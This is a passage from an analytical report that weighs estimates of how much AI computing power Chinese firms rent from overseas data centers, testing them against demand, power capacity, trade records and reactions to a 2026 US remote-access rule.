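Someone may have swapped the two percentages, since 22 percent for remote access would fit exactly. The 24 percent may instead describe an earlier date or a narrower group of companies than the 4.6 million does. The discrepancy is about 100,000 H100e, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

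The Korean headline adds the two shares and describes 46 percent of China's AI computing as dependent on Nvidia. This leaves out chips that Chinese firms bought lawfully from Nvidia, so the real dependence is greater. According to ServerNews, the institute projects that US-designed chips will account for 5.7 million of 8.8 million H100e in 2027, or about 65 percent. Almost half of the 5.7 million would be rented, and the rest would be chips inside China that firms had bought legally or smuggled.

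Rentals were projected to nearly triple in a year, while the computing power held inside China would grow by about two thirds, from 3.6 million to 6.0 million H100e. Renting would supply 43 percent of the total growth. The new licence requirement has made the figure of 2.8 million H100e rented at the end of 2027 outdated as a forecast, but it is still useful as an estimate of what Chinese firms might have rented without the rule.

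As a rough comparison, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the US lead in computing power in 2027 would double, from 6 times what Chinese firms have to 12 times, if Washington enforced controls on remote access and smuggling and stopped licensing H200 sales to China. If US computing power stayed the same, Chinese firms would lose half of theirs. Half of the institute's 8.8 million is 4.4 million. Ending all rentals would remove 2.8 million, so fewer H200s and smuggled chips would have to account for the other 1.6 million. Those proportions are plausible, but Rhodium's figure combines all three measures, so it can't confirm the institute's number for rentals.

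### Renting as a share of Chinese computing power

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had lawfully bought 460,000 H100e from foreign companies, obtained 452,000 through smuggling and bought 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, for a total of about 1.82 million held in China. They could use another 1,026,000 remotely, bringing the total to 2.84 million. Remote access therefore makes up 36 percent of the total and adds 56 percent to the computing power held in China. Journalists don't always make clear which percentage they mean.

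King writes that ChinaTalk's figure of about 1 million H100e would increase China's computing power by "at least 80%". That would be true only if China held no more than about 1.28 million H100e, but ChinaTalk puts China's total at 1.82 million. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference, since ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.36 million without smuggled chips. Epoch AI, whose data King used for global sales, describes nearly 300,000 H100e as roughly a quarter of China's legal imports and domestic production combined, which implies a total of about 1.2 million. King's percentage looks right if smuggled chips are excluded, but it is too high if they are included.

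| Estimate | Rented (millions of H100e) | Held in China (millions of H100e) | Rented share of total | Increase from renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 | 1.82 | 36% | 56% |
| ChinaTalk, with Epoch AI's smuggling median | 1.03 | 2.02 | 34% | 51% |
| King's percentage applied to ChinaTalk's figure | 1.03 | At most 1.28 | At least 44% | At least 80% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 22% | 28% |
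| Institute for Progress, end of 2027, without new rules | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32% | 47% |

The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At the power use assumed earlier for the Oracle cluster, that would be about 1.1 million H100e if they were all H100s and 1.4 million if they were all B300s. Using those numbers in ChinaTalk's count would reduce renting's share to 27–29 percent, although some of the additional chips may have been smuggled in 2026, after ChinaTalk's count.

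A comment under the ChinaTalk article cites an official figure that might help check ChinaTalk's base. The figure, from a Chinese government speech, is 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing in China at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is between ChinaTalk's counts for China with and without smuggled chips. If they are 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million, and ChinaTalk's base would be far too high.

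The uncertainty about rentals still affects renting's estimated share more than these differences do. If ChinaTalk's other three numbers are right, its range for remote access means that share could be between 25 and 50 percent.

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e for all Chinese computing power. Those limits are very close to the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its four component estimates, so the total would reach either limit only if all four errors went the same way. If the errors were independent, a 90 percent range would be closer to 2.2 million to 4.0 million. But they may not be independent, since a chip that an analyst wrongly places in a Malaysian data center may be in China. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites are an obvious candidate for this mistake.

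### Why agreement near 1 million is weak evidence

ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress both estimated about 1 million, and King's estimate of 670,000 is within ChinaTalk's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would provide, because the groups used much of the same data.

King and ChinaTalk both drew on press reports about the same few tenants. The Oracle cluster dominates ChinaTalk's simulation and very probably King's floor. If SemiAnalysis forecast too large a cluster, or if ByteDance uses less of it than people in the industry believe, both estimates are too high, and averaging them would not remove the error. King cites ChinaTalk for "about 1 million", so that number shouldn't be counted twice. The institute may have had better sources, but the public evidence available to it in October was mostly the same.

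Estimates of chip smuggling also borrow from one another, and there the borrowing is easy to trace. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward. Epoch AI based its assumptions about how many vendors sold smuggled chips, and how many each one sold, on those of CNAS. It also added its own database of alleged diversions, which gave it a partly independent check. Nobody has published a comparable database of rentals.

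A more serious problem is that the estimates are for different dates. ChinaTalk published its estimate of 1,026,000 in April 2026, while the institute's estimate of 1.0 million is for the end of December 2026. If both were correct for their dates, Chinese firms would have added almost no rented capacity in eight months. Yet the institute expected rentals to grow by 180 percent in 2027. If rentals had grown at that pace during 2026, a total of 1.0 million in December would mean only about 500,000 in April, which is below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

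The most likely explanation is that ChinaTalk's figure included capacity that wasn't yet running. SemiAnalysis had forecast the Oracle cluster's size for mid-2026, and the Aolani deal, which ChinaTalk cites, was still a plan in March. If so, 1 million is a reasonable estimate for late 2026 but too high for April. But ChinaTalk may have been right about April and the institute too cautious. At the institute's projected growth rate, 1 million in April would have become about 2 million by December.

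## Checks from demand, power, trade records and the 2026 restrictions

The estimates near 1 million H100e share so many sources that they are better tested against evidence that doesn't start from counting rented chips. This evidence includes how much computing Chinese AI services need, how much electricity is available to overseas data centers, trade and billing records, and how companies responded when Washington moved to restrict the rentals.

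### Working back from demand

The day after ChinaTalk published its supply-side count, another of its writers published an estimate of how much computing power China's AI industry needs. The two did not share their numbers until both had finished. The demand estimate was about 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the supply-side total for chips in China and abroad.

The calculation begins with inference. Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and similar uses require 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that build AI models into their own software. ChinaTalk reached that figure by estimating US business demand, partly from OpenAI's disclosures, and assuming that China's was 40 percent as large. The 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e. Chips that serve users spend much of their time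 waiting for requests, so ChinaTalk divided 237,000 by 55 percent, which gives 431,000 installed chips.

The training estimate starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50 percent for suspected underreporting. Scaling this up to twenty labs and state bodies, with allowances for failed runs, experiments and other kinds of model, gives about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, this requires 128,000 H100e. Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100e.

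The last step multiplies this by five because ChinaTalk assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed, in reserve or between jobs. That figure comes from conversations and commonly proposed ranges, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that the result is extremely sensitive to it.

This step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips idle between requests and training chips idle between runs. The number working is 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year). If those 271,000 are 20 percent of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e, or half the published figure. In a fleet of 2.8 million, less than 10 percent of the chips would be working, just below the range the author considers plausible.

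| Share of all chips working | ChinaTalk's total (millions of H100e) | Total if idle time counts once | Rentals implied by ChinaTalk's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 0.9 | Under 0.1 |

The last column subtracts the 1.82 million H100e inside China, according to ChinaTalk's supply-side count. Rentals could be anywhere from almost nothing to 3.8 million, so the match at 20 percent is probably luck. Chinese firms clearly do rent, even though the chips in China would cover all the demand at 20 percent if idle time counts only once. Industry experts told the magazine Caijing, in the article that Wallstreetcn reprinted, that China has plenty of low-end and mid-range computing but not enough high-end chips for training very large models. A total can't show that shortage if it treats all H100e as interchangeable.

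The training figure is harder to reconcile with the rental estimates. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance, at its forecast size of 600,000 H100e, would be almost five times the 128,000 that the demand estimate allows for training in the whole country. The cluster may be much smaller than forecast, it may do a lot of inference, or the training estimate may be far too low. The estimate probably is too low, because at 40 percent of peak speed its 298 million H100e-hours amount to about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for only four models at the Diffusion Rule's threshold. That is a small annual budget for twenty organizations, several of which compete near the frontier.

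### What the power figures allow

Electrical capacity is harder to hide than a contract. The earlier estimate for the Oracle cluster assumed that an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and a B300 about 2.6, including servers, networking and cooling. At those rates, a gigawatt can run about 710,000 H100s or 385,000 B300s, and the B300s would have the computing power of about 960,000 H100s. Many data-center contracts leave cooling out of their capacity figures, in which case a gigawatt could run perhaps a quarter more chips.

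Structure Research found that contracted data-center capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Wallstreetcn. The usual figure for the overseas leases of China's largest cloud companies, about 4 gigawatts, is a projection for 2029. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect those leases to double between 2026 and 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026.

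| Capacity | Gigawatts | Millions of H100e if all H100s | Millions of H100e if all B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, contracted, end of 2023 | Under 0.4 | Under 0.3 | Under 0.4 |
| Johor, contracted, reported August 2026 | Over 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Chinese overseas leases, 2026 | About 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Chinese overseas leases, 2029 (projected) | About 4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| All data centers in China, 2026 | Over 24 | 17 | 23 |

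The last row shows that data center power can be a poor guide to the number of AI chips, which is a reason for caution about the other rows. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, which could in theory run at least 17 million H100s. The highest published estimate for AI chips in China at the end of 2026 is 3.6 million H100e. Chinese chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's, but most of the gap must come from ordinary servers and empty space. New data centers in Malaysia probably devote more of their power to AI. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, counted about 3 gigawatts under construction there. They go too far in arguing that AI is the only possible use for so much capacity in one place, since cloud companies also need room for storage, websites and recommendation systems.

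Contracted capacity may also take years to start operating. By November 2026, only 55 of the 117 data centers that Malaysia had approved were operating, according to Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). If half of Johor's contracted power was running and all of that half supplied AI chips, the state would have had 0.8 to 1.1 million H100e across all tenants, including American companies. If the Oracle cluster had reached its forecast size and stood entirely in Johor, it would need more than half of that power, which is possible but would leave surprisingly little for the other tenants.

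The 2 gigawatts of leases set an upper limit only for the leased buildings. Chinese firms generally fill such space with their own servers, so restricted chips could be there lawfully only if another company owned them. Everlyn and colleagues exclude the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds, which are the chips in question here. For those, they cite SemiAnalysis's 2025 article on Oracle, so they add no independent evidence about the size of that cluster.

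Power supply is a better test of the highest and lowest estimates. A million H100e would need only 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts, which the region could supply. King's ceiling of 9 million would need 9 to 13 gigawatts, most of the roughly 15 gigawatts that Everlyn and colleagues count in the Asia-Pacific region outside China. Chinese firms could rent that much only if a large part of it were in the United States or Europe.

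### Trade and billing records

Customs data show large numbers of servers moving through Southeast Asia, but not who uses them. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of this mismatch arises because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Shanghai, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

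The customs category also covers ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than the US average, after a sharp rise in 2026. Prices that high are good evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips. But they don't show who uses the servers, because Malaysia and Indonesia would import the same machines for new data centers whether the tenant was Microsoft or ByteDance.

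China's import records are better evidence that chips went there. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026 and say that much of it consists of direct imports into China. At those prices, $11 billion buys roughly 24,000 to 31,000 servers with eight chips each. That is about 200,000 to 250,000 chips, or 500,000 to 630,000 H100e if all were Blackwells. Some of the imports may have been lawful, since Washington began to consider licences for H200-class chips in January 2026. Servers imported into China don't count as overseas capacity, and the $11 billion excludes chips that Malaysian companies bought and rented out remotely.

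Nvidia's accounts have a similar limitation. Wallstreetcn reports that customers with a Singapore billing address provided 15 percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, or about $2.7 billion, at the end of 2023, and that the share later settled at around 22 percent. It also reports that more than 99 percent of the equipment billed there left Singapore and that large cloud companies distributed it to data centers across Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that a billing address is not a delivery address and denied that the sales involved illegal diversion to China.

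Much of this equipment probably ended up outside Southeast Asia. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, $2.7 billion would buy 90,000 chips, which need about 125 megawatts. A year of sales at that rate would have needed about 500 megawatts, more than all the capacity then under contract in Johor. Singapore and other countries had room for some of the equipment. The Singapore share therefore can't be used to count chips in the region, let alone chips rented to Chinese firms.

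### Megaspeed and chips in the wrong column

Megaspeed is a Singaporean neocloud founded in 2023. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Nvidia approved it within four days of its founding and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Public filings document some of Megaspeed's ties to Alibaba. According to Tan Ai Leng, Malaysian filings show that Megaspeed is the parent of Speedmatrix, the firm that reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor. Singapore filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, provided financing to Speedmatrix, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne. If Alibaba helped pay for the chips it used, the arrangement was closer to ownership than an ordinary cloud rental is.

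The claims about where Megaspeed's chips ended up are less certain. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, which was generally legal before the November rule. Megaspeed denies the much more serious allegation that it illegally moved chips into China. In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A listing reflects the US government's judgment and doesn't require a court to find that anyone broke the law.

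Later that month Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. The report is evidence that restricted chips are inside China, but Huang's link to the data center doesn't prove that the chips passed through Megaspeed.

Rentals are hard to estimate from import records because the same record fits several outcomes. A chip that Megaspeed brought to Malaysia may have been rented to Alibaba there, smuggled on to Shanghai, or used by a customer with no connection to China.

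If one analyst treats all the chips Megaspeed imported as rented to Chinese firms and another treats the 50,000 missing from its sites as smuggled, adding their results would count those 50,000 twice. The error would be about 110,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of the central rental estimates.

The problem may extend to other companies. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought servers and that a substantial portion of them went on to China, according to AsiaOne. Prosecutors have charged Supermicro's co-founder and two others, none of whom has been convicted. Anyone relying on sales records alone would have counted the servers that allegedly went to China as Southeast Asian capacity.

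### How companies reacted to the November rule

Chinese companies began looking for more overseas capacity before BIS published the rule. On November 12, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some firms had contacted data-center operators about reserving Nvidia chips and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so, as AsiaOne reported. Smaller labs were considering similar steps. They feared that the Nvidia scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. Two of the sources said traders were also stockpiling restricted chips in China's grey market. These accounts show that firms valued the access, but the inquiries and internal discussions may not have led to signed contracts.

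After the rule came out, two large tenants publicly discussed its effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training timelines for the company's next models. Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its overseas data-center expansion and said it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

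Lau's remarks are more useful because he linked the loss of overseas chips to the training of particular models. Companies have to be careful about what they tell investors, but they could still overstate the harm, since a new US rule is a convenient excuse for a late model. They also have reasons to play it down, and Lau added that Chinese firms would eventually rely on domestic chips, which he said were progressing fast. Neither company gave a number. Losing Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan would be enough to explain a delay, so the warning is compatible with a national total well below 1 million H100e.

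Suppliers went further than the rule required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). A complete halt would also affect orders from US-headquartered companies, which don't need the new country licence, so the halt is better evidence of Nvidia's caution during a scandal than of how many servers were meant for Chinese tenants.

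Malaysia's response was much narrower. Its investment authority planned to advise data-center operators not to host or serve the seven companies on the Entity List, according to Tan Ai Leng. The advice doesn't cover ByteDance or Tencent, so it is almost no help in estimating the size of the market.

The reaction of lenders and data-center operators is tied more directly to Chinese demand. Nanos and colleagues wrote on December 4 that operators who had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article.

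If the $12.58 billion were all rental contracts priced like Tencent's, at $80,000 per B200, it would cover about 157,000 chips, or 390,000 H100e. That is large next to an estimated total of 1 million, and it is calculated from dollar values rather than chip counts. But the $12.58 billion may include customers outside China, and some of the contracts were probably for chips not yet installed. Delayed business may also return if BIS grants licences.

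AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run more inference overseas, which would reverse the usual pattern. The rule gives them a reason to do so, because a rental small enough to need no licence is far too small for training a frontier model but large enough for answering many users' questions.
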